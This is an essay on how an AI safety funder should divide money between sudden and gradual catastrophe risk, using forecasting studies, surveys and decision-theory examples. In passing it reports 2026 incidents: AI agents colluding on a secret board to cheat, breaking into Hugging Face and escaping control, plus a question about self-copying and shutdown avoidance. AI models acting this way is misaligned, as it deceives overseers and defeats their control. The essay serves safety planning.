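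The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held regular video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly questions that events would settle by 2030.

By the end, the two groups could explain each other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the increased response to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025)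 likewise reports that four months of discussion in an earlier and larger tournament did not materially move either side.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics generally wanted demonstrations instead of theory. The agent incidents of 2026 are closer to what they asked for than anything available in May 2023, so their forecast of 0.12 per cent may be out of date.

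The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) is good evidence that disagreement about the total risk can survive long, careful discussion. It is much weaker evidence about how people divide that risk between sudden and gradual catastrophe, because its definition of existential catastrophe left out most of gradual disempowerment. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A booming economy in which people had permanently lost all influence would not have qualified. In a comment on the study, Greenblatt called the focus on extinction confusing, because he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI.

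The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad at some point in the next thousand years. The concerned group's median probability was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

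That gap of 405 years matters for grants even if both groups are equally worried about the eventual outcome, because funders who expect different dates will disagree about what can usefully be done now. A funder who expects the change in 2450 has little reason to think that a programme for today's civil servants will affect it, and can leave most of the problem to later generations.

### Tools, agents and the off switch

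Severin Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* was broader and much less intensive. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academic researchers. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no clear difference between the texts. Only 87 respondents reached the final part after the reading, so the survey could easily have missed a small effect.

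The answers formed two clusters, with some experts seeing AI as a tool that people can control and others expecting advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That is possible, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to read about how to supervise it.

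The statement about turning AI off concerns both how likely catastrophe is and how easy it would be to prevent. An expert who agrees with it thinks catastrophe is unlikely because the remedy is easy, so a survey that recorded only the low probability would leave out that reason. If someone showed that a capable system could evade shutdown, the expert might conclude that catastrophe is both more likely and harder to prevent.

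None of the nine statements in Field's survey covered gradual catastrophe. One respondent raised it anyway, writing that the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk was that it comes from rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". The survey did not measure how many others would have agreed.

Some of the disagreement may also be social. For both groups in the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. If so, relying on peers is a sensible way to learn, but it also means that 11 people who agree may not have reached their view independently.

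A funder has to decide how far to trust such agreement. A commenter on *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* pointed out that a funder who looks for neglected projects and ignores other grantmakers' opinions will tend to overrate what she finds, since some projects lack money because others noticed a flaw. But if she defers too much, she counts the same evidence twice and repeats other people's mistakes. The commenter knew of no rule that avoids both errors.

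## Should a funder back both, or put everything on the better bet?

Investors spread their money because they dislike swings in their own wealth. Suppose two shares have the same expected return, move independently, and typically end a year 20 per cent above or below that return. An investor who holds half of each cuts the typical swing to about 14 per cent without lowering her expected return. She values this because losing half her savings would hurt her more than gaining the same amount would help.

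A funder who wants the greatest expected reduction in risk has no such reason to spread. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, points out in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that a foundation faces nothing like bankruptcy if its grants fail. In *Giving your all* (1997), the economist Steven Landsburg imagines a donor who plans to give first to CARE, an aid charity, and then to the American Cancer Society. Hearing that a stranger had just given to CARE should not change her first choice. Her own gift to CARE does the same good as the stranger's, so her second gift should go to CARE too.

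### One choice, three answers

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the danger from AI is sudden and a 40 per cent chance that it is gradual. Work on either danger helps only if that danger is the real one. Spending the whole budget on the real danger would be worth 100 points, whichever it is. Let x be the share of the budget that goes to work on sudden catastrophe.

With constant returns, every dollar achieves as much as the one before. The funder gets 100x points if the danger is sudden and 100(1 − x) if it is gradual, so the expected result is

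60x + 40(1 − x) = 40 + 20x

Her expected points rise with x, so she should put everything on sudden catastrophe, for an expected 60. She should do the same if the chances are 51 and 49 per cent.

With square-root returns, the expected result is 60√x + 40√(1 − x). It is highest when the next dollar does equal good on both sides:

30 ÷ √x = 20 ÷ √(1 − x)

Rearranging and squaring gives x ÷ (1 − x) = 9/4, so x is 9/13, or about 69 per cent.

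The minimax regret rule ignores probabilities and minimizes the funder's largest possible regret, which is the gap between what she achieved and what she could have achieved had she known which danger was real. With constant returns, her regret is 100(1 − x) if the danger is sudden and 100x if it is gradual. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at x = 1/2. This even split depends on equal stakes. If preventing a sudden catastrophe were worth 200 points, the regrets would be equal at x = 2/3.

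| Share for sudden catastrophe | Expected result, constant returns | Expected result, square-root returns | Greatest regret, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 69% | 54 | 72 | 69 |
| 50% | 50 | 71 | 50 |

Under square-root returns, a funder who splits her money evenly loses little more than a point compared with the best allocation, while one who backs a single side loses 12. Under constant returns, the even split loses her 10 points, a sixth of what she could expect. If she followed minimax regret, she would still choose that even split when she was 99 per cent sure that the danger was sudden, and would give up almost half of what she could expect. The rule may suit a funder who has no idea of the probabilities, but one with even a rough estimate should use that estimate instead.

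### Could risk aversion justify spreading?

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Lara Buchak (2023) argues that donors need not maximise expected value. In her theory, a person values a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, with a weight that depends on the chance of getting it. A risk-avoidant person gives an improvement less weight than its probability. In one of Buchak's illustrations, the weight is the square of the probability, so a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.64 and a probability of 0.4 gets 0.16.

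With these weights and constant returns, putting everything on sudden catastrophe is worth 36 points, because a 0.6 chance of 100 points gets a weight of 0.36. An even split is worth 50 points, because it brings 50 whichever danger is real. Buchak concludes that risk-avoidance can be a good reason to divide a donation.

That calculation assumes the funder cares about how many points her money earns. If she cares only whether humanity survives, Buchak's formula gives survival a weight smaller than its probability, but the weight rises whenever the probability does. Even a very risk-avoidant funder should therefore choose the split with the highest chance of survival, which under constant returns still means putting everything on sudden catastrophe. If some catastrophes are worse than others, risk-avoidance gives her a reason to concentrate on preventing the worst, such as extinction, before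 a loss of control that leaves people comfortable, but no reason to spread her money.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, similarly distinguish aversion to risk in how the world goes from aversion to risk in one's own contribution. They argue that if donors cite risk aversion as a reason to diversify when concentrating has greater expected value, they must be averse to risk in their own contribution. They also argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, the wish for the world to be better.

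Suppose 100 foundations can each either do one unit of good for certain or take an independent, even chance of doing three units and otherwise doing none. If every foundation chooses the certain option, together they do 100 units. If they all take the gamble, they can expect to do 150, with less than one chance in 1,000 of doing fewer than 100. Choosing the certain option protects each foundation's own record, but when they all do it, the world is almost certainly worse off.

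In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greaves adds that someone who wants to be certain of making a difference should not work on extinction risk, because one person's contribution is very unlikely to change the outcome. If the foundation were this cautious, it would move all $100 million out of AI safety. In *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019), James Snowden goes further than Greaves and colleagues and rejects risk aversion in any choice between gambles with other people's welfare.

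### What if the 60 per cent is wrong?

The funder may have little confidence in her 60 per cent estimate, but this alone doesn't change the best split. If she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 40 or 80 per cent, the average is still 60, and under constant returns she should still spend everything on work addressing sudden catastrophe.

The range of probabilities can matter if the funder refuses to average over it, as people averse to ambiguity do. The most cautious of them judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range. Funding only work on sudden catastrophe is then worth 40 points, because the chance that a catastrophe would be sudden might be only 40 per cent, while an even split is worth 50 points whatever the chance is. Unlike risk aversion, this reasoning can favour splitting the money even when only survival counts.

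This result is sensitive to its assumptions, though. If the range ran from 55 to 65 per cent, the most cautious funder would put everything on sudden catastrophe, since even the low figure is above 50. With the wider range, a funder who weighed both the most and least favourable probabilities would also put everything there, unless the least favourable one got at least three quarters of the weight. Nobody can say exactly how wide the range should be or how cautious to be, so a funder could justify either backing both or putting everything on one.

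Karnofsky suggests that errors in the estimates strengthen the case for spreading, but in his example spreading does better only if returns diminish. He imagines ten kinds of giving, one of which, unknown to the funder, is 1,000 times as valuable as it looks. Spreading the money evenly is sure to include that one. Under constant returns, putting everything on one at random has the same expected value, because the one-in-ten chance of picking it is offset by giving it ten times as much.

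### Worldviews, parliaments and bargains

Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor, protecting farm animals or preventing global catastrophes. He recommends worldview diversification, which means putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible.

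His case rests largely on diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk, he guesses that ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, putting the whole budget behind it achieves 10 units of good (5 × 2), while dividing the budget equally achieves 14 (5 from the best and 1 from each of the other nine).

The argument is weaker with only two options. If decisive work is five times as good as accumulative work and returns follow the same curve, an even split achieves 6 units, putting everything on decisive work achieves about 6.2, and the best split, 10 to 1, achieves about 6.6. If the two are weighted at 60 and 40 per cent instead, the best split on this curve is about 64 to 36. Karnofsky accepts that a worldview whose opportunities are orders of magnitude better should probably get the money despite diminishing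 returns.

He makes another argument for cases where people have different values. Before knowing who will be rich, they could agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will support some of the others' causes. On his curve, the rich person would achieve about half as much by her own standards, and the others would gain far more. This argument fits disputes about whether a comfortable future without human control would be a catastrophe, but it applies much less well to disputes about the likelihood of a coup, because people who want the same outcome can compare evidence instead of dividing the money.

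A moral parliament applies a similar idea to one undecided person, who imagines delegates for each moral view, in proportion to how far she believes it, and lets them decide her budget. In an epistemic parliament, the delegates represent beliefs about facts. Suppose 60 delegates expect a sudden catastrophe and 40 expect a gradual one. A majority vote gives everything to work on sudden catastrophe. If the delegates instead use a standard bargaining formula, which maximises x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, where x is the share for work on sudden catastrophe, they settle on a 60–40 split. The split therefore depends on which voting rule the funder chooses. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, considered treating its worldviews as agents that could make deals with one another, and conceded that the process would need many deep judgement calls.

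Bargains between real donors have a firmer basis. Suppose one funder expects a sudden catastrophe and another expects a gradual one. Each values a dollar spent on its own favourite work at 1, on the other's at 0.2, and on shared work at 0.7. If each spends a dollar on its favourite, both value the result at 1.2, compared with 1.4 if both spend it on shared work. But either could get 1.7 by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so such deals need trust or a joint fund that neither side can easily redirect.

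A funder might also back both to maintain expertise. Karnofsky expected his foundation's views to change within a decade and wanted staff who could then expand a programme quickly. This is a good reason to employ someone who understands gradual disempowerment, but it doesn't justify a large share of the budget. He saw a huge benefit in having one full-time specialist on a cause, supported by one to three informed colleagues, and rapidly diminishing returns beyond that. Keeping a handful of outside researchers employed would cost more, but still only a small part of $100 million, and the foundation could spend less if other funders already paid them.

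### One donor and the whole field

Karnofsky does not recommend worldview diversification to somebody giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. Snowden likewise thinks the most persuasive reasons for supporting several charities apply to large grantmakers. A donor with $10,000 can't use up the best opportunities on either side, so her last dollar does about as much good as her first. She should give all of it to the side where the next dollar does more good. A researcher has even more reason to specialise, because expertise takes years to build.

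The field can stay mixed even if everybody in it specialises. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says that if everyone gave to the best charity available at the time, money would go to one charity until it had no room for more funding, then to the next best, and so on. In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), a debate between two bloggers, Ozy argues that most people should support one charity, but that different people will choose different ones. Scott replies that arguments for variety often confuse the wish to avoid a terrible outcome (disaster aversion) with the fact that the best opportunities run out (low-hanging fruit). If a field wants the greatest expected reduction in risk, the fact that the best opportunities run out is enough to justify a mixture, and no donor has to split a gift to achieve it.

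This works smoothly only if donors can see what others have given. If 100 donors with the same information choose at the same moment, they will all choose the same side. *Diversity In Giving* (2011) reports a friend's suggestion that when people's choices are correlated, individuals might need to diversify or choose partly at random. Suppose each of the 100 gives the same amount and has a 69 per cent chance of picking sudden catastrophe. About 19 times in 20, work on sudden catastrophe will receive between 60 and 78 per cent of the total. Under square-root returns, errors of that size lower the return by less than half a point out of 72, and no donor has to assess both kinds of work.

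Large funders have a harder problem because they react to one another. Suppose a second funder wants accumulative work to have $60 million in total, expects others to provide $40 million, and plans to give the other $20 million. If the foundation now gives $15 million, the second funder cuts its grant to $5 million and moves the other $15 million to alignment research. The foundation wanted to protect public institutions, but in effect it has paid for alignment research. To avoid this, the foundation could agree on the total with the second funder beforehand, or choose projects that the second funder would never support.

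Funders may also wait for each other to pay. According to Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share evaluators and the cost of grants, commercial investors get a larger stake by being early, but philanthropists all want to be last, because a project that others have paid for leaves them more money for their own favourites. On the platform, funders who want the same project divide its cost in proportion to their giving in that round. If one gives $30 million and the other $10 million, they pay $7.5 million and $2.5 million towards a $10 million project. The smaller funder could still save its $2.5 million by hiding its interest, so the rule reduces the temptation to wait but doesn't remove it.

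Other funders may also have left a gap because they saw a flaw. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, by an anonymous grantmaker, denies that projects passed over by major funders are mostly bad. In the grantmaker's experience, many of the best cheap opportunities go unfunded while prestigious, easily explained projects receive huge sums.

How much a rejection should count depends on whether reviewers judge independently. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a reviewer turns down 80 per cent of the bad ones and 40 per cent of the good ones. One rejection lowers the chance that a proposal is good from a half to a third, and three independent rejections lower it to 11 per cent. If all three reviewers follow the same adviser, the chance stays at a third. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world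 do this work, so independent rejections are probably rare.

For work on accumulative risk, a funding gap is even weaker evidence of a flaw, because funders have received few proposals to reject. The foundation should ask whether anyone has turned a project down and why, and treat a lack of applicants as a different problem.

### Bets that fail together

Projects that rest on the same assumption tend to fail together. Suppose a foundation backs four alignment projects, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, and any one success would be enough. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent. If all four succeed when models' written reasoning reveals what they are doing, and fail otherwise, the chance is 30 per cent. The expected number of successes is 1.2 in both cases, but successes after the first add nothing. So even a funder with no aversion to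 risk should want alignment projects that rest on different assumptions.

The reverse holds when humanity needs every project to succeed. If efforts to prevent a sudden catastrophe and a gradual one each have an even chance of success, both succeed 25 per cent of the time when they are independent, and half the time when they succeed or fail together. A foundation therefore has less reason to worry about assumptions shared between the two kinds of work than about those shared by several attempts at the same one. But splitting the budget doesn't protect it if a shared assumption is wrong. If alignment theory and new public institutions both need ten years, funding both doesn't protect against dangerous AI arriving in two years.

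Funding for all these projects also tends to rise and fall together. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity. Its seven co-founders also say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. At that valuation, the company's pledge alone would be worth $50 billion across all causes, but an 80 per cent fall in the share price would reduce it to $10 billion.

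In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies will lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's estimate was 10 per cent, and said their own guess would be higher, if anything. These are guesses from one model and one person, but a 10 per cent chance of losing most of the field's future income is worth planning for.

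Chen also suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, have a lot of their wealth tied to AI, as do AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Stan adds that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. For example, Coefficient funds Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A crash could therefore weaken the groups that scrutinize AI companies as well as the companies themselves.

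Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding could be worth much less in a world where AI companies have crashed. That is plausible for decisive risk if the crash happens because AI progress has stalled, but a crash could have other causes. Chen mentions that a government might shut Anthropic down and favour another company's system. The suggestion is less plausible for accumulative risk, because a deep recession would strain the institutions that accumulative work tries to protect. A market collapse is one of the disruptions in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario. One commenter said Anthropic employees seem to think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, but the commenter didn't know whether they were right.

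The investor's case for diversification does apply to money a funder has not yet given away. Suppose the field would have $500 million a year if AI companies prosper and $100 million if they crash. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar would do five times as much good after a crash, other things being equal. Donors who can exchange AI shares for safer assets at a fair price should do so, unless a crash would also make safety work less than a fifth as useful. A foundation whose assets have little to do with AI can simply keep some money in reserve to fund good projects on either side if their usual donors can't.

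## What is it worth to learn more before committing?

A foundation that doesn't know whether a sudden or a gradual catastrophe is the greater danger can spend some of its money finding out. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. It is zero if nothing the foundation could learn would change its choice.

Suppose, with invented figures, that spending the whole budget on decisive work would certainly yield 1 unit of good, while spending it all on accumulative work would have a 25 per cent chance of yielding 3 units and would otherwise yield nothing. Returns are constant, so splitting the budget has no advantage. Without learning more, the foundation can expect 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 units from accumulative work, so it chooses decisive work and gets 1 unit.

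If it could find out for certain whether accumulative work would succeed, it would choose that work in the 25 per cent of cases where the answer was yes, and decisive work in the rest. Its expected yield would be

(0.25 × 3) + (0.75 × 1) = 1.5

The answer is therefore worth half a unit. If finding it takes a share c of the budget, the yield falls to 1.5 × (1 − c). This equals 1 when c is one third, so the foundation gains only if finding the answer takes less than a third of its budget.

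Research rarely gives a certain answer. Suppose accumulative work has a 25 per cent chance of success, and a pilot project predicts the outcome correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether the work would succeed or fail. The pilot correctly predicts success in 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent of all cases, and wrongly predicts it in 0.75 × 0.2 = 15 per cent.

| Pilot's result | How often | Chance that accumulative work succeeds | Expected yield of accumulative work | Best choice |
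|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 35% | 20 ÷ 35 = 57% | 1.71 | Accumulative, yielding 1.71 |
| Unfavourable | 65% | 5 ÷ 65 = 8% | 0.23 | Decisive, yielding 1 |

The expected yield with the pilot is (0.35 × 1.71) + (0.65 × 1) = 1.25, so the foundation could pay up to a fifth of its budget for it. Other funders could use the result too. If funders with a combined $1 billion would all act on it, the pilot would be worth up to $200 million to the group but only $20 million to a foundation with $100 million. Funders who decide alone will therefore pay for too little research.

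A pilot that is right only 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing here, because even a favourable result would give the foundation no reason to change its grants. Such a result would raise the estimated chance of success from 25 to 33 per cent, at which point accumulative work yields 1 unit, the same as decisive work.

When returns diminish, almost any new information about the risks changes the ideal split, but small corrections reduce total risk very little. Suppose a field divides its money 67–33 because it puts decisive risk at 20 per cent and accumulative risk at 10. If decisive risk turns out to be 15 per cent, the ideal split is 60–40. If returns are logarithmic and each doubling of spending removes 10 per cent of either risk, moving the money would lower total risk by only about 0.035 percentage points.

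### Probability or tractability?

Suppose $100 million of decisive work would lower total risk by 1 percentage point. Suppose also that the chance of a gradual catastrophe is equally likely to be 5 or 15 per cent, and that $100 million of accumulative work is equally likely to remove 1 or 15 per cent of that risk. On average, accumulative work would lower total risk by 0.8 points (8 per cent of 10 per cent), so a foundation that learns nothing more would choose decisive work.

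Learning the probability would raise the expected reduction to 1.1 points. If it was 15 per cent, the foundation would switch to accumulative work and expect 1.2 points, and otherwise it would stay with decisive work and expect 1. Learning the tractability would raise the expected reduction to 1.25 points, because accumulative work would be worth 1.5 points if it turned out to be tractable. Research on tractability is therefore worth two and a half times as much as research on the probability. If the foundation knew that the probability was either 8 or 12 per cent, learning which one was correct would be worth nothing, since even at 12 per cent accumulative work is worth only 0.96 points, less than the 1 point from decisive work.

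The comparison could go the other way for someone who thinks a gradual catastrophe may be practically impossible. But tractability is often easier to learn about than likelihood. Weeks of discussion barely moved forecasters' estimates of existential risk, whereas a trial of AI representatives, or a test of whether officials catch planted errors, could produce results within a year or two. Such trials can't show whether rival states would accept restraint, so a funder whose main doubt concerns treaties would learn little from a successful trial in one ministry.

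### The search for informative questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which future events would teach people most about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10 per cent likely and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

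Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these forecasts to draw up a shortlist. The same eight, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25 per cent on average, then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts, who put the risk at 17 per cent, each answered up to six. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much each answer could be expected to reduce a person's uncertainty about extinction.

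| Event | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
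| By 2050, US charitable giving collapses, or corruption or autocracy rises sharply | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The interviews seem to produce better questions than forecasting websites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular ones from the websites. The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable, because the differences between them were not statistically significant and some scores depended largely on one person's opinion. For example, one superforecaster gave the 2030 event in the table only a 0.5 per cent chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk a hundredfold if it happened.

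These scores are of limited use for dividing a budget. They measure how much an answer would change someone's beliefs, and a person can become much more worried about extinction without preferring different grants. The scores also concern only extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which may be why the decline of institutions scored so low. The experts also expected to learn about nine times as much from the questions due in 2050 or later as from those due by 2030, and those later answers will come too late for anyone making grants now.

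People who disagree about AI risk also need different evidence. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried participants would learn most from questions about alignment, and sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. The foundation should pay for evidence that would change its own grants, even if forecasters find other questions more informative.

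None of the shortlisted questions is due to be answered before 2030, and only one of the 75 is due in 2026. For that one to be answered yes, two of three things must happen: AI writes review articles that appear in good journals, AI alone writes commercial apps, and a large majority of leading mechanical engineers say they could not do their research without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, does not appear to have published an answer. Anyone can forecast the most informative questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the public forecasting website Metaculus.

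One shortlisted question counts as a yes if, by 2030, a leading AI company reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. OpenAI seems to have met this condition already, since The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports the company's account of models that set up a secret message board to swap notes on cheating. The superforecasters had predicted that a yes would roughly triple their estimates of extinction risk, while the experts expected to change theirs by about a tenth. Asking both groups again would be an easy way to test whether people update their estimates as they say they will.

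The question about shutting down a power-seeking system is less clear. Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that OpenAI stopped training its latest models as accounts of rogue agents increased. But the question requires developers to try to disable or destroy a particular system, and a pause in training may not qualify.

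### What each danger shows in advance

There are no past AI takeovers to study, and years without one provide little evidence about the risk. If a funder thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 per cent, ten years without a takeover should raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to 54 per cent.

We can learn more from near misses, and there are now many to study. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could use such evidence. It breaks a danger into a chain of events. Experts estimate how often the chain would start, how likely each step is and how much harm would follow, and simulations combine their estimates. The results also show which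 step the experts are least sure about, so a funder knows what to test next.

Murray and colleagues have mostly tried the method on cyberattacks and intend it to cover loss of control as well. They do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. For now, the method is more useful for sudden dangers than for gradual ones.

A sudden catastrophe might also come with some warning. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that some people saw one of OpenAI's agent incidents as a "warning shot". But such warnings come only from systems that fail to hide what they are doing, or don't try to. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would give no warning, so a period without incidents should reassure us least about this case, which is the most dangerous.

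Gradual harms produce measurable trends. Statisticians already publish labour's share of national income (the part people earn by working), and a funder could also track how often officials overrule the software that advises them.

How soon a trend becomes clear depends on its size. Suppose labour's share moves up or down by about 1 percentage point a year for ordinary reasons. A steady fall of 1 point a year would take about four annual figures to stand out from chance, and a fall of 0.2 points a year would take about 11. In both cases the share would have fallen by only 2 or 3 points by then, so the trend would be detected early enough to be useful. It would take longer to show that AI caused the fall, and that people who had lost income had also lost influence.

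### Is accumulation too complex to track?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of many small disruptions, which would make her accumulative hypothesis less useful for reducing risk. She replies that the complexity is an advantage. Once researchers recognise that harms spread between the economy, politics and other parts of society, they can decide what to monitor, including critical thresholds, compounding effects and early signs of instability. In her view, the paperclip story is simple and elegant because it leaves out most of how AI interacts with society. She also wants researchers to simulate these interactions and check the models against history and controlled experiments.

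A more realistic model isn't necessarily more useful, although an overly simple one can direct attention to the wrong dangers. A simulation with hundreds of interacting parts might fit past data and still be compatible with almost any future. As long as nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie, a funder who sees trust in the courts fall by 5 points cannot tell whether it is time to act.

A stronger, more modest reply is that a funder only needs to find a measure that would change how she divides her money, not predict the whole path to a catastrophe. Recovery time is a good candidate, because some complex systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. If hospitals needed a week to recover from a cyberattack in 2026 and a month to recover from a similar one in 2029, she would have a reason to spend more on resilience, even without knowing which attack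 might cause a collapse. This measure suits the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but it would miss gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a breakdown.

### Can gradual work wait?

One funder might conclude that because gradual harms are visible as they build up, money should go to sudden dangers now and to gradual ones once the trends look bad. Another might conclude that gradual work is urgent, because people get used to slow changes and lose the power to reverse them. Which of them is right depends on timing. Waiting is safe only if

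time until the warning is clear + time needed to respond < time until the loss is irreversible

Suppose a clear warning takes five years to arrive, a response takes another eight, and the loss becomes irreversible after twelve. If a funder waits for the warning, the response will finish a year too late. If people had already drafted the laws and trained the specialists, the response might take only four years and finish three years before the deadline. Getting the warning two years earlier, through better indicators, would also be enough. So even if most accumulative work can wait, measurement and preparation probably can't. New donors or help from aligned AI might speed up the response, but neither would help once the loss was irreversible.

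The time until the loss is irreversible is the hardest of the three to estimate, and most indicators don't measure it. Labour's share of income shows what people earn, but not whether they could still win a strike or remove a government that had stopped needing them. Direct tests of reversibility would be more informative. For example, a public agency could switch off its AI systems for a week and see whether its staff could still do the work. If they could in 2027 but not in 2029, the agency would know roughly when it lost the ability to go back.

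Waiting is easier to justify for problems that people can still fix later, such as a weak power grid, than for a loss of political power, which takes away their means of fixing it.

### When waiting costs more than it teaches

In the opening example, certain knowledge raised the expected yield from 1 to 1.5. Suppose the foundation has to wait for that knowledge, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the catastrophe can no longer be prevented, which would make its money useless. The expected yield is 1.35 after one year of waiting and 1.09 after three. After four years it is 0.98, so the foundation would have done better to choose decisive work at the start. The pilot that is right 80 per cent of the time would have to produce its result within two years to be worth waiting for.

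Delay loses this much only if it applies to the whole budget. The foundation should go ahead with every grant it would make whatever the answer, which probably includes the best shared work, and hold back only the money it could spend differently depending on the answer.

The economics of irreversible choices gives a further reason to hold some money back. Suppose a permanent institute would cost 1 unit and have a 40 per cent chance of being worth 3 units, but would otherwise be worth nothing. Founding it today has an expected net gain of (0.4 × 3) − 1 = 0.2. If the next year will show whether it would succeed, waiting has an expected net gain of 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8, because the money is spent only if the institute would succeed. The extra 0.6 is the option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. So although the institute looks worth founding today, it is better to wait unless a year's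 delay would destroy more than three quarters of the gain from waiting.

A foundation can't recover money it has sunk into an institute, which is a reason to wait before committing. But waiting could mean missing a chance to prevent a catastrophe, which is also irreversible. A foundation can survive a bad grant, so the risk of missing that chance should usually matter more to it when the grant is small. It should therefore be slow to endow a permanent institute and quick to make one-year grants.

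A small early programme can be worth funding just for the option to expand it later. Suppose a foundation will learn over the next few years, at no cost, whether accumulative work would succeed, again with a 25 per cent chance, and ignore any losses from delay. If it would, a foundation with experienced staff and tested indicators could expand at once and get 3 units. One that started from nothing would get only 1.8, because hiring and training would use up much of the remaining time. Without an early programme, the expected yield is (0.25 × 1.8) + (0.75 × 1) = 1.2. With a programme that costs 5 per cent of the budget, it is 0.95 × 1.5, or about 1.43. A foundation with $100 million should therefore pay the $5 million, even though it has a 75 per cent chance of never expanding the programme.

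The option loses most of its value if the foundation could hire the same people quickly later. It is also worth little if the foundation would not act on a favourable result, and organisations often find reasons to carry on as before. If the board had only an even chance of acting on such a result, the 80 per cent pilot would be worth half as much. The board should therefore write down, before paying for any research, which results would make it move money and how much.
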